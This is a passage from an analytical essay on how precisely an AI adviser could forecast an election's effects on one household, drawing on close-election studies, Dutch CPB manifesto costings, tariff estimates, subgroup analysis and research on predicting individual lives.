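Marx, Pons and Rollet think turnovers help because new leaders have a reputation to build and long-serving ones do not. Perceived corruption does fall after a turnover, and economic policy changes more, although in no consistent direction. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If governments get worse the longer they hold office, replacing a long-serving one should bring the greatest benefit. The estimated benefit was instead larger where the previous turnover was more recent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

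In an earlier account of the research for VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their work, they also report that narrowly electing a left-wing candidate had no discernible effect on a country's performance. An adviser who had read only this could fairly say that the evidence doesn't favour either side.

A newer study, López-Villalba and Ruzzier's *Ideology and Corruption* (2026), does find a difference. It used close contests among 1,025 national elections in 116 countries to compare left-wing governments with all others. In the four years after the election, an index of political corruption was 13.2% higher under left-wing governments than the average under the rest. They compare the increase to moving from the United Kingdom's level of corruption to Greece's. Left-wing governments did not spend or tax more as a share of the economy, but they owned more of it and regulated it more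 heavily, and their civil services were less meritocratic.

These changes were concentrated in countries with weak checks and balances, so the average is a poor forecast for a voter in Denmark. The index is based on experts' judgements of how corrupt a government is. Some earlier studies that did not use close elections linked corruption to right-wing governments instead. Even if the result holds, "left-wing" covers very different parties over seven decades.

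### What investors expected

Financial markets offer a different kind of evidence. Investors can lose money if they misjudge an election's consequences, so price changes as the result becomes clear show how they expect each winner to affect the value of their assets.

In *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2007) studied the 2004 American presidential election, when early exit polls pointed to a victory for John Kerry but the count gave the presidency to George W. Bush. They compared changes in asset prices with changes in each candidate's chances on a prediction market, where people bet on the result. For example, suppose Bush's chances rose from 50% to 90% in a few hours while share prices rose by 0.8%. Dividing 0.8% by the 0.4 change in probability implies that investors valued shares 2% more highly under Bush than under Kerry. Because so little else happens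 in a few hours, the method avoids most of the confusion of comparing whole presidencies.

Investors expected higher share prices, higher interest rates, higher oil prices and a stronger dollar under Bush. Snowberg and colleagues found a similar difference in 2000. They estimated from betting odds going back to 1880 that electing a Republican president raises share values by 2% to 3%.

Girardi (2020), in *Partisan Shocks and Financial Markets*, studied 758 national elections around the world since 1945. Narrow left-wing victories caused share prices to fall substantially in the short term, while government bonds barely moved. The falls were larger and lasted longer in developing economies and where the left's economic programme was more radical.

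Comparing close wins with close losses also solves a problem that Girardi describes in an online appendix. If investors already expect the left to win, share prices will have fallen before the vote, and the drop afterwards will understate the effect. Suppose a left-wing victory lowers share prices by 5% and investors put its chances at 80%. Prices will already have fallen by four points before the vote, and a win will lower them by only one more. In a race at even odds, a narrow left-wing win lowers prices by 2.5% and a narrow loss raises them by 2.5%, so the difference between the two is the full 5%.

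A share price reflects the profits that investors expect a company to earn for its owners, and those can rise without anybody else gaining. If a company earns 100 a year before tax and a new government cuts the tax on profits from 30% to 20%, the owners keep 80 instead of 70. The shares may then rise by about 14%, even though the company makes and sells exactly what it did before. The government loses 10 in revenue, which it must recover through other taxes, lower spending or borrowing, so a person with no shares could easily end up worse off. A higher minimum wage, by contrast, might lower share prices and raise her income.

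Shares may also rise because investors expect the whole economy to grow, in which case she might gain through higher wages or a better chance of finding work. She can't tell from the price which explanation is right. The muted response of government bonds suggests that investors did not usually expect a left-wing victory to damage the public finances. That fits a shift of income away from shareholders better than a general collapse, though the radical cases may be different. Many people who think they own no shares hold some through a pension fund, so the price itself may matter to them a little.

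Share prices on election night also don't predict how shares will do over the following term. In Blinder and Watson's data, American shares returned 8.35% a year under Democrats and 2.70% under Republicans, although that gap could well be due to chance. This doesn't prove the election-night investors wrong, because prices adjust at once to the winner's expected effect, and later returns depend mostly on events nobody foresaw.

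### Populist leaders

Research on populists provides the strongest case that the choice of national leader can have large effects. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch identified 51 presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020 whose politics centred on a struggle between the people and an elite. Fifteen years after such a leader took office, output per person was about 10% lower than it would have been under a plausible non-populist alternative.

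A 10% loss over 15 years means growth is about 0.7 percentage points slower each year. That would be hard to notice in any one year, but if a voter's pay followed the national average, she would earn 45,000 instead of 50,000 by the end. A four-year study could easily miss most of that loss, which may be why VoxEU's account of the close-election research reports no discernible effect from narrowly electing an illiberal candidate.

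The estimate depends on how well the three economists worked out how each country would have grown without its populist. They compared the country with a weighted mix of other countries, choosing weights so that the mix had grown at nearly the same pace before the populist took power. For example, if a mix of 60% one neighbour and 40% another had matched the country closely for years, the mix's later growth serves as the estimate of how the country would have grown otherwise. This assumes that the country would have kept pace with the mix under a different leader. But voters often turn to populists when something is already going wrong, such as a debt crisis or a loss of trust in institutions, and the same trouble might have slowed growth under anyone.

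The 15-year horizon also includes the effects of decisions that the original voters did not make. Some populists stayed in power for many years while others soon lost it, so the later figures also reflect what their successors did. The 10% is an average for countries where a populist came to power, and it does not isolate the effect of one election result.

An adviser would have to decide whether a candidate belongs among the 51 leaders before applying the figure to them. Scholars disagree about who counts as a populist, and the candidate's supporters would probably reject the label. If the adviser didn't explain the classification, the voter would get a number without seeing the reasoning behind the most contested part of the forecast.

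## How much can be calculated for one household before the vote?

An AI adviser can forecast changes in a household's taxes and benefits more reliably than other effects of an election, because governments and parties publish the rules. If a party names a tax rate, anyone who knows a household's earnings can work out what that rate would cost it. National averages are much less useful for estimating the effect on one family's budget.

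### From a published plan to a sum of money

A household calculator is a computer model of a country's tax and benefit rules. The user describes a household by its ages, earnings, rent and children, and the model works out the income left after taxes and benefits. It does this once under the baseline, meaning the rules that will apply if policy does not change, and once under the party's rules. The effect of the plan is the difference:

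effect = N(household, party's rules) − N(household, baseline rules)

N is the household's income after taxes and benefits. To compare two parties, the user subtracts one party's effect from the other's, which cancels the baseline.

Dutch health insurance is a good small example. Insured adults pay each year's medical bills themselves up to a limit called the deductible, which was 385 euros in 2026. The government that left office after the October 2025 election had planned to lower it to 170 euros by 2030. According to *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025), in which CPB, the Dutch government's economic planning bureau, costed the parties' election plans, the centrist liberals of D66 wanted a deductible of 385 euros. The conservative liberals of the VVD and the Christian democrats of the CDA wanted 440 euros, while the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA and the farmers' party BBB kept the planned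 cut to 170.

A person whose care costs c under a deductible of D pays the smaller of c and D. For example, one partner in a couple might need 900 euros of care in a year and the other 100 euros.

| Plan | Deductible | The couple pays | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, GroenLinks-PvdA, BBB | 170 | 270 | 0 |
| D66 | 385 | 485 | 215 more |
| VVD, CDA | 440 | 540 | 270 more |

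A full calculator would also include the insurance premium, which falls when patients pay more themselves. Suppose D66's plan cut the premium by 120 euros per adult. The couple would save 240 euros and come out 25 ahead. If each partner needed 900 euros of care, they would pay 430 more in deductibles and end up 190 behind. If neither needed any care, they would gain 240. The result would also differ for a low-income couple, because the state allowance that helps them pay the premium shrinks when the premium falls.

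So even with exact rules, the answer can depend on something the household doesn't know, in this case how ill its members will be. A calculator also assumes that people claim every benefit they qualify for, though many don't. A simple one holds earnings fixed, so it leaves out any effect of the plan on jobs, prices and growth.

### Tools that voters can already use

PolicyEngine, a non-profit, runs free calculators for the United States and the United Kingdom. A visitor can enter a household's details, change a tax or benefit rule and see the effect on the household's income. Coded rules calculate the results, and PolicyEngine has used Anthropic's Claude to explain them in plain language. PolicyEngine's models are open source, so an AI agent that can run programs can run them itself.

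In the Netherlands, the budgeting institute Nibud publishes results for example households each September, after the government presents its budget. CPB does not make projections for example households. In Britain, PolicyLens' *Policy analysis library* lists 142 modelled policies by party, from 22 for Labour to 43 for the Greens. Each entry covers a single measure, such as the Greens' minimum wage of £15 an hour.

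A chatbot connected to a calculator can turn "I rent, I have two kids and I work three days a week" into the inputs the calculator needs. Turning a manifesto into rules is harder. "We will cut taxes for working people" has no rate, threshold or start date, so somebody has to supply them. If the chatbot does, the result will look exact but depend partly on its guesses about what the party means.

### Ten manifestos under the same rules

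The Dutch get around this problem by having the parties do the translation. CPB has costed election plans since 1986, when only three parties took part. By 2017, eleven of the fourteen eligible parties did. Official bodies in Australia, Canada and Belgium have since begun similar work, as CPB's *Checking election promises is important to voters* (2019) describes.

Parties submit a list of concrete measures, and CPB costs that list rather than the published manifesto. It estimates how the measures would change public finances, wages, prices and employment, and then the effect on households' purchasing power, meaning how much their income can buy. Unlike the simple calculator, these estimates account for changes in pay and prices.

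The October 2025 edition covered ten parties and the years 2027 to 2030. These are its figures for the three parties that went on to govern together, in percent per year, including the baseline:

| Households by gross income | Baseline | D66 | VVD | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Lowest fifth | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second fifth | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Middle fifth | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
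| Fourth fifth | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Highest fifth | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The ranking is clear for a voter in the middle fifth, with D66 first, the VVD second and the CDA last. If her household had 40,000 euros a year to spend and followed the median for all households, it would have the equivalent of about 41,790 by 2030 under D66's plan and 41,300 under the VVD's.

These are medians, so half the households in each group do worse than the figure given. The VVD's plan raises the median above the baseline but also raises the share of people in poverty in 2030 from 2.6% to 3.5%, partly because it makes unemployment and disability benefits less generous. Under the plans of ChristenUnie, Volt and JA21, which would replace much of the tax and allowance system, results vary widely even among households with similar incomes.

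CPB says the publication is not a voting guide. According to Ad Valvas' *CPB analysis*, CPB's director, Pieter Hasekamp, repeated this at the launch and added that there is more to life than economics. CPB also warns readers not to treat the results as forecasts. It largely ignores whether a plan can be carried out, and it expects that achieving everything within one term would be difficult and in some cases impossible. It includes such measures anyway to show what the parties intend.

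CPB considers the figures useful for comparing parties. If the world economy turns out worse than expected, purchasing power will be lower under every plan, but the gap between two plans should change much less. The baseline cancels out for the same reason when a household calculator compares two parties.

The gap also depends on the numbers inside the model, such as how many more hours people work when their taxes fall. *Evaluation of Dutch election programs*, a study of earlier costings, tested this for five manifestos, using the core of one of CPB's models. It ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which reruns a model many times with randomly drawn values for its uncertain numbers. It found the range of outcomes surprisingly small but advised caution when parties' results are close. That is a reason not to rank the CDA against the BBB, whose medians are both 0.6. The test did not cover the possibility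 that the plans would never become law.

Some voters had no official figures for their party because the far-right PVV, the Party for the Animals and the Socialist Party stayed out of the costing. Jaspers (2025), in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, a sceptical magazine piece, also lists the far-right Forum voor Democratie. DutchNews.nl's *How do Dutch political parties aim to boost spending on defence?* (2025) expected the PVV to become the largest party in parliament, yet an AI adviser asked to compare it with the VVD would have had an official costing only for the VVD. Some parties object on principle. When the Party for the Animals declined in 2023, a spokesman said that "not everything of value can be expressed in money", as DutchNews.nl's *More parties say no to manifesto economic impact checks* reported.

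### What the three parties agreed

D66, the VVD and the CDA formed a government in February 2026, and the planning bureaus analysed their agreement in the same way as the manifestos. *Analyse Coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026), by CPB and the environmental planning bureau PBL, projects that median purchasing power will grow by 0.2% a year under the agreement, against 0.6% in the baseline. The baseline median had not changed since October, so the whole shortfall comes from the agreement.

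The median was 0.6% or higher under each of the three parties' manifestos, so their agreement was worse for the typical household than any of the manifestos. The example household would have about 40,320 euros by 2030, about 650 less than in the baseline and nearly 1,500 less than under D66's manifesto. Lower-income households would lose slightly more than higher-income ones. According to DutchReview's *Low income?*, purchasing power would not grow for households on up to about 32,000 euros a year, while those above 115,000 would gain 0.3%.

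One of the two measures that caused most of the loss was a higher deductible of 520 euros in 2030, more than any of the three had proposed. The couple in the example would pay 620 euros, 350 more than in the baseline. Part of the increase may reflect rising health spending, because the government's bill, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, links the deductible to that spending again.

The other was to limit the yearly increase in tax thresholds and credits, which normally follow inflation. If a tax credit of 3,000 euros rises by 0.5% to 3,015 instead of by 2.5% to 3,075, the taxpayer loses 60 euros although no tax rate has changed. The money was for defence, which all three parties had promised to spend more on.

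Some people stood to lose far more than the median of 0.4% a year. The agreement lowered the maximum for benefits based on previous pay. According to the benefits agency UWV, 77,500 people were at the existing maximum in 2025 and would lose 926 euros a month before tax. For lack of data, the purchasing-power figures include this cut only for unemployment benefit. Using the median as a forecast would have greatly understated the loss for someone on a high disability benefit.

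The plan then changed again, because the coalition held only 66 of the 150 seats and needed opposition votes to pass anything. According to Pascoe's *The 2027 budget* (2026), the plans the government presented in September no longer included the faster rise in the pension age or the lower maximum for disability and maternity payments, and they delayed the shorter unemployment benefit until 2029. They also set the 2027 deductible at 400 euros, instead of the bill's target of about 455. Marieke Blom, chief economist at ING bank, said in EenVandaag's *Miljoenennota uitgelegd* (2026) that "very little" of the coalition agreement was left.

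The groups expected to gain or lose also changed. *CPB verwacht koopkrachtdaling in 2027* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reported that in August CPB expected purchasing power to fall by 0.3% in 2027, with only pensioners gaining. The government then added a support package reportedly worth 1.7 billion euros. *Koopkracht daalt volgend jaar volgens Prinsjesdagstukken licht* (Dagblad010, 2026) reported that most groups would now lose 0.1% to 0.2%, while the lowest-paid workers would gain 0.2% and pensioners 0.3%. In February the lowest incomes had been expected to lose most, but that forecast was an average over four years, so it is not comparable with the one for 2027.

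By this stage a calculator works very well. The budget raises the income tax rate from 35.75% to 36.23% on earnings up to 39,200 euros, and from 37.56% to 38.16% on earnings between 39,200 and 78,400 euros. Someone earning 50,000 euros will pay 188 euros more on the first part and 65 more on the rest, or 253 in all, not counting a slightly larger tax credit for people in work. This calculation was not possible until almost eleven months after the election.

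### How often plans become policy

The 2026 coalition agreement matched the governing parties' manifestos unusually poorly. In his Leiden doctoral thesis, *Van woord tot akkoord*, Bolhuis (2018) compared CPB's costings of manifestos with its costings of the resulting coalition agreements for nine elections between 1986 and 2017. He tested how well the weighted average of the governing parties' manifestos predicted each agreement.

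For the purchasing power of all households, in data starting in 1998, the correlation between manifestos and agreements was 0.93, so agreements generally promised more in years when manifestos promised more. The correlation would be just as high if every agreement fell short by the same amount, but agreements were on average only 0.01 percentage points lower. The median of the D66, VVD and CDA manifestos, weighted by seats (26, 22 and 18), was about 0.86%. Their agreement came to 0.2%, more than 0.6 points lower.

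Bolhuis's result is less useful to a voter than it looks, because it rests on only six elections and uses the parties that ended up governing, which nobody knows on polling day. Someone who voted for D66 because of its 1.1% would also have had to predict its coalition partners.

The match was also weaker for particular groups than for households as a whole, with much lower correlations for people on low incomes and on benefits, to whom the outcome matters a lot. Agreements were 0.37 points better for benefit recipients than the manifestos had been, and 0.15 points worse for people on middle incomes. Bolhuis suggests that negotiators look at the purchasing-power tables several times during the talks and "repair" the distribution.

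He found the most consistent gap in taxes. From 2002 to 2017, households got less tax relief than the governing parties had promised, by an average of 0.52% of GDP, and often got a tax rise. Companies often got a tax cut, although the manifestos had usually raised their taxes. The 2026 agreement follows the same pattern for households. Measured against the baseline, the VVD's manifesto cut household taxes by 6.4 billion euros by 2030, D66's cut them by 1.6 billion and the CDA's left them unchanged, but the agreement raised them by 4 billion. An adviser could therefore correct for this by expecting less household tax relief than any Dutch party promises.

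Elsewhere, political scientists have counted how many pledges parties keep instead of estimating effects in euros. The largest such study, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* by Robert Thomson, Terry Royed, Elin Naurin and colleagues (2017), covered more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. Contrary to their reputation, parties that entered government were highly likely to keep their promises, especially if they governed alone. In coalitions, a pledge was more likely to be kept if the party held the prime minister's post or a partner had promised something similar. In Thomson's earlier work on Dutch economic pledges, support in the coalition agreement also made a pledge more likely to be kept.

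This gives an adviser a rough way to weight a calculation. A tax cut promised by a party likely to govern alone deserves more weight than the same cut promised by one of three prospective coalition partners. Suppose a plan is worth 600 euros a year to a household, and the party has a 50% chance of entering government and a 60% chance of passing the plan if it does. If the plan has no other route into law, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 600, or 180 euros a year. But a count of kept pledges gives each one equal weight, and a party can keep nine small promises while breaking the one that mattered to this household.

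### Tariffs promised and tariffs imposed

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Donald Trump proposed tariffs of 10% to 20% on all imports and 60% on goods from China, which he could impose largely on his own if he won. Kimberly Clausing and Mary Lovely, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, estimated in May 2024 that the 10% version would cost a typical middle-income household at least 1,700 dollars a year. They raised the figure to more than 2,600 dollars after he mentioned 20%. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, estimated the cost to the average household at 1,900 to 7,600 dollars, depending on the size of the tariffs and whether other countries retaliated.

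A household's loss from a tariff can be estimated much as a household calculator would do it. An importer who pays a 10-dollar tariff on a 100-dollar coat can pass the cost on to the shopper, and economists had found that most of the cost of Trump's first-term tariffs fell on businesses and consumers in the United States. Multiplying the share of a household's spending that goes to imports by the tariff rate gives a first estimate of its loss as a share of its spending. It is uncertain how much of the tariff foreign sellers will absorb and how far shoppers will switch to other goods.

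The tariffs Trump imposed differed from the ones he had described. The extra rate on Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025 and fell to 30% a month later, while the European Union and Japan settled at 15% for most goods. As the rates changed, the Budget Lab lowered its estimate of the tariffs' cost to the average household from $3,800 a year in April 2025 to about $1,700 in November. Its estimate of the average tariff rate fell much less over the same months, from about 22.5% to about 17%, so much of the revision must have come from something other than the rate.

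The November figure happens to equal the one from May 2024, although it describes different tariffs and an average household instead of a middle-income one. The forecasts' basic assumption, that Americans would bear the cost of tariffs, largely held up. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in early 2026 that American companies and consumers had borne nearly 90% of the cost of the 2025 tariffs. But companies absorbed part of it at first, so households did not face the full amount immediately. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours lower taxes, put the cost for 2025 at about 1,000 dollars per household.

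In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law used to impose many of the tariffs did not allow them, and the administration turned to other laws to replace them. A voter who heard in 2024 that Trump's tariffs would cost her family money got sound advice about the direction of the effect. But the amount changed with each negotiation and court ruling, and no calculator could have included those before the vote.

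## Can an average effect be narrowed down to one voter?

Published rules determine only part of how a change of government affects a household. Whether a voter's employer hires more people or her landlord raises the rent depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. To forecast these effects, an advisor has to average how similar people have fared under each party. Using a narrower group can bring that average closer to what one voter would experience, but only up to a point.

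### Governors and groups of workers

In *Political Parties and Labor-Market Outcomes* (2015), Louis-Philippe Beland matched elections for governor with data for the income years 1977 to 2008 from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. By comparing close elections, he found that Democratic governors raised the annual hours of Black workers relative to white workers, which narrowed the earnings gap between them.

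To separate the groups, Beland adds two terms to the close-election equation. In simplified form:

Y = α + β·win + δ·(win × Black) + γ·Black + f(margin) + controls + ε

"Black" is 1 if the worker is Black, f(margin) is a smooth curve in the margin of victory, and the controls include age, education, state and year. β is the effect of a Democratic governor on a white worker, and δ is the extra effect on a Black worker. The total effect on a Black worker is therefore β + δ. The term γ·Black accounts for gaps between Black and white workers that exist under either party.

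A later review, Beland (2016), in *Political Parties and economic outcomes*, covers the income years 1993 to 2013 and adds immigrants and other minorities. The first row below gives the effect on white natives, and the other rows give the extra effect on each group:

| Group | Chance of having a job | Hours worked in a year | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| White natives | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.4% (not significant) | +0.5% (not significant) |
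| Black workers | +1.8 points | +2.3% | +2.7% |
| Immigrants | +1.5 points | +1.4% (weakly significant) | +3.7% |
| Other minorities | +1.1 points | +2.1% | +1.3% (not significant) |

For a Black worker earning $30,000 a year, 2.7% is $810. The margin of error runs from about 0.1% to 5.3%, or roughly $30 to $1,600. These gains are compatible with Dynes and Holbein's finding that party control barely affects states as a whole. If Black workers earn a tenth of a state's income and gain 2.7%, the state's income rises by less than 0.3%, which a study of state averages would probably miss.

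A group's average earnings can also change even if no existing worker's pay does. In a draft of *Political Parties and Labor Market Outcomes* (2012), Beland reported that men's yearly earnings were 2.2% lower under Democratic governors, and he attributed most of the drop to more low-paid people having jobs. Suppose ten workers earn 40,000 each, and two people without jobs then find work at 22,000. Average earnings fall from 40,000 to 37,000, although two people are better off and nobody is worse off. An adviser would therefore be misreading the 2.2% figure if they told a man with a steady job to expect that much less.

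The evidence on immigrants is mixed. Beland and Unel (2018), in *The impact of party affiliation of US governors on immigrants' labor market outcomes*, found that immigrants were more likely to have a job, worked more and earned more under Democratic governors. Another close-election study, *Give a fish or teach fishing?*, found that they were more likely to get out of poverty. But Kim (2024), in *Party Affiliation of Governors and Internal Migration of Low-Skilled Immigrants*, found that Hispanic immigrants' position in the labour market worsened relative to white natives, and that narrow Democratic wins led more low-skilled Hispanic immigrants to leave the state and fewer to arrive. Both could be right, because "immigrants" includes software engineers as well as farm labourers. A farm labourer from Mexico who asked how an election would affect people like him could get opposite answers,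 depending on which group the adviser put him in.

Unions give most of their political money to Democrats, yet Beland and Unel's *Governors' Party Affiliation and Unions* (2018) found no significant effect of the governor's party on union membership or on union workers' hours and earnings. Their working paper, *Democrats and Unions* (2015), estimated the effect on union members' weekly earnings at 0.2% relative to other workers, with a margin of error from about −2.8% to +3.3%. That range includes an effect as large as the one on Black workers' incomes.

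### Searching through many groups

An adviser could keep dividing the groups until one matched the voter. Tchuente, Kakeu and Francois (2021) tried this in *The Forest Behind the Tree*, using Beland's data and sorting Black workers into twelve groups by earnings and hours. None of the twelve earned more under Democratic governors. Two groups worked more hours, while the lowest earners with the longest hours worked fewer.

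Three significant results in 24 tests (twelve for earnings and twelve for hours) are about what chance would produce. Tchuente and colleagues accept results at the 10% level, so 24 tests would give 2.4 false alarms on average if there were no effects. The lack of other significant results is also weak evidence that no other effects exist, because smaller groups give less precise estimates. A governor's policies can also move people into a different group by lengthening their hours, so a group under Democrats may not contain the same kind of people as the same group under Republicans.

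Beland and Unel found what looks like a similar false alarm. They estimated the effect of a Democratic governor on joining and on leaving a union for workers in each of five income bands, which made ten estimates. One was significant at the 10% level, with workers in the middle band 0.4 points more likely to join. They sensibly concluded that there was no effect, but someone who had tested only the middle band might have reported one.

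A chatbot could search much further, since ten yes-or-no facts about a voter, such as whether she rents or has children, define 1,024 groups. If the winning party made no difference to any of them, tests at the usual 5% level would still show a significant effect in about 51. Even where an effect is real, the significant estimates tend to be too large. Suppose the true effect on a group is 1% and the estimate has a standard error of 2%. Only estimates beyond about 3.9% in either direction count as significant, so any significant estimate is at least about 3.9 times the size of the true effect.

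Researchers guard against this by naming their groups in advance, requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests, or checking a result on data they have not used. These methods do not increase the number of elections they can study. By Beland's count, governors who had won by five points or less served a total of 359 years between 1980 and 2013, or about 90 four-year terms. Everyone in a state has the same governor, so surveying more people in those states would not add any terms.

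### What a perfect group average leaves out

Suppose these problems were solved, and an adviser had an exact estimate for every group, however finely described. Statisticians call this a conditional average effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(A) − Y(B) | X = x]

Y(A) and Y(B) are the potential outcomes under each winner, X is the list of recorded traits, x is one voter's answers, and E is the average over everyone who would give the same answers. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), the average effect for this group is the most specific average that measured traits can support. The effect on one voter can differ from that average, and data cannot determine it without strong assumptions.

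People who match on every recorded trait can still differ in something nobody recorded, as *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) explains. Imagine two 41-year-old nurses who both rent, have one child and earn the same salary. One works at a clinic that depends on a state contract party B would cancel, and the other does not. Party A's victory might be worth 20,000 to the first nurse and cost the second 500 in tax. If half of all such nurses worked at each kind of clinic, the conditional average would be a gain of 9,750, which is wrong for both of them. It even shows a gain for the second nurse, who would lose money, and *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) also warns that an average can get the direction wrong for an individual.

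*On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)* (2021) objects that researchers increasingly use "individual treatment effects" for what are really conditional averages. An AI adviser that estimates such an average could easily describe it to a voter as "the effect on you."

The average is still useful. If the second nurse knew no more about the clinics' contracts than the adviser did, and cared only about money, A would be the better bet for her, just as a patient may reasonably choose the drug that works for more people. The estimate can support the claim that A is the better bet given what she has told the adviser, but not the claim that she will be better off under A.

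### When 60% do well under one party and 50% under the other

A simple outcome, doing well or not, makes it possible to calculate how much remains unknown. Suppose an adviser knows that among people with exactly a voter's traits, 60% do well if A wins and 50% do well if B wins. It is tempting to conclude that A's victory helps one person in ten and harms nobody. That is possible, but so is something very different:

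| Out of 100 people like the voter | If A's victory harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Do well whoever wins | 50 | 10 |
| Do well only if A wins | 10 | 50 |
| Do well only if B wins | 0 | 40 |
| Do badly whoever wins | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 people do well under A and 50 do well under B. But in the first column, the election matters to only 10 people, all of whom do well only if A wins. In the second, it matters to 90 people, 40 of whom do well only if B wins.

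If a is the share who do well under A and b the share who do well under B, the limits are:

- only under A: from max(0, a − b) to min(a, 1 − b)
- only under B: from max(0, b − a) to min(b, 1 − a)

If 60% of people do well under A and 50% do well under B, the share who do well only under A could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the share who do well only under B could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. Interviewing another million people would make the 60% and 50% figures more precise, but it would not narrow these ranges, because nobody lives under both winners. The data can sometimes rule out the possibility that A's victory has the same effect on everyone. For instance, if incomes are more spread out under A than under B, A cannot have added the same amount to everyone's income.

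One way to narrow the ranges is to make an assumption. If A's policies harm nobody, the first column must be right, but the voter is trying to find out whether they would harm her. Another way is to find a trait that matters. Suppose half of these people are renters, of whom 90% do well under A and 20% under B, and half are homeowners, of whom 30% do well under A and 80% under B. The overall figures are still 60% and 50%. But between 70% and 80% of renters do well only under A, and at most 10% do well only under B. A voter who rents has learned a lot, provided that the difference between renters and owners is real and not a chance result of searching through many groups.

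### A small gain among large ups and downs

Effects on a voter's income are harder to forecast, because household incomes rise and fall for many reasons other than who governs. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used survey data on American families from a child's birth to age 9 to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. Household income was among the most predictable outcomes, but its R² of 0.53 still left 47% of the variation unexplained.

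Suppose household incomes average 50,000, with a standard deviation of 30,000. The unexplained part of income then has a standard deviation of 30,000 × √0.47, or about 20,600. Now suppose two households have the same predicted income, one lives under A and the other under B, and A adds 1% on average, or 500 a year. The gap between their incomes has a standard deviation of 20,600 × √2, or about 29,100, which is nearly sixty times the gain. If the unexplained part follows a bell curve, the household under A has the higher income 50.7% of the time.

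Changes would probably be smaller over four years than over six, but even if the unexplained part were half as large, the figure would be only 51.4%. With the unexplained part at its original size, A would have to add about 7,400 a year for its household to come out ahead 60% of the time.

This calculation compares two different households rather than the same household under each outcome, so 50.7% is not the chance that A's victory would help a particular voter. Some of what happens to a voter would happen whoever won. For example, she might have the same stroke, or her employer might go bankrupt, in either case. If A's victory adds 500 to every household's income, every household is better off under A, although none could tell from its bank balance. If it adds 2,000 for half of them and takes 1,000 from the other half, the average gain is also 500, and the comparison between two households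 would still come out close to 50.7%, but only half of the households are better off under A.

### How well can anyone predict a life?

To forecast how a voter would fare under each winner, an advisor would have to predict much about her life. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) reports a large public test of such predictions, the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age 9. They also received six outcomes from when the child was 15 for half the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the others.

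The 160 teams that submitted valid entries did poorly. The best R² was about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for eviction, layoff, job training and the child's grit. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error about 11% smaller than guessing the average for everyone, and 0.05 makes it 2.5% smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

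Large differences between groups do not make individuals predictable. Life expectancy differs widely between American social groups, but Breen and Seltzer (*Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*) found that social and demographic traits explained less than 2% of the variation in how long American men born in 1910 lived. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that points to unexpected events as a likely reason lives are so hard to predict.

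In a direct successor to the Challenge, Cantrell and colleagues used the same survey and up to 15,160 models for each outcome. On the outcomes that both studies predicted, they did about as well as the winning teams. Across all their outcomes, the median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of them the predictions were no better than giving everyone the average. They used standard machine learning rather than language models, so their result doesn't show how much newer AI would add.

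*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that did include newer methods. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some used a survey, and some used government registers covering about six million people. Sivak and colleagues scored the entries by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the people who had a child and wrongly flags fewer of those who didn't. The best survey model scored 0.76, and the best register model 0.59. A language model and a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots), both trained on the registers, each scored 0.57.

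Sivak and colleagues also estimated the upper limit on how accurate such predictions can be. They simulated births with everything known except the luck of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. Even then, a model could score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey data, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Real models still score below that limit. The contest took place in 2024, so its language model is old by now.

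*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 52,000 people in a German household survey and tested it on 13,000 others. The model predicted the right type of next life event, such as a new job, a marriage or a diagnosis, 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best older method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0% for the older method. That is progress on timing, but nearly two in three of these combined predictions were still wrong, and the model gives no reliable measure of its own uncertainty.

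Chatbots without such training seem to predict differences between groups better than differences between individuals. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) gave six current models profiles of people from the World Values Survey and asked how satisfied with life each person would be. The guesses largely preserved the differences between social groups but varied much less than people's real answers. This is not necessarily a mistake, because cautious guesses should vary less than the truth, but it means that two people with similar profiles will tend to get similar forecasts even if their lives are very different.

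None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But even an accurate prediction of someone's life would not by itself show how much of it depends on who governs.

### Effects that are large and nearly certain

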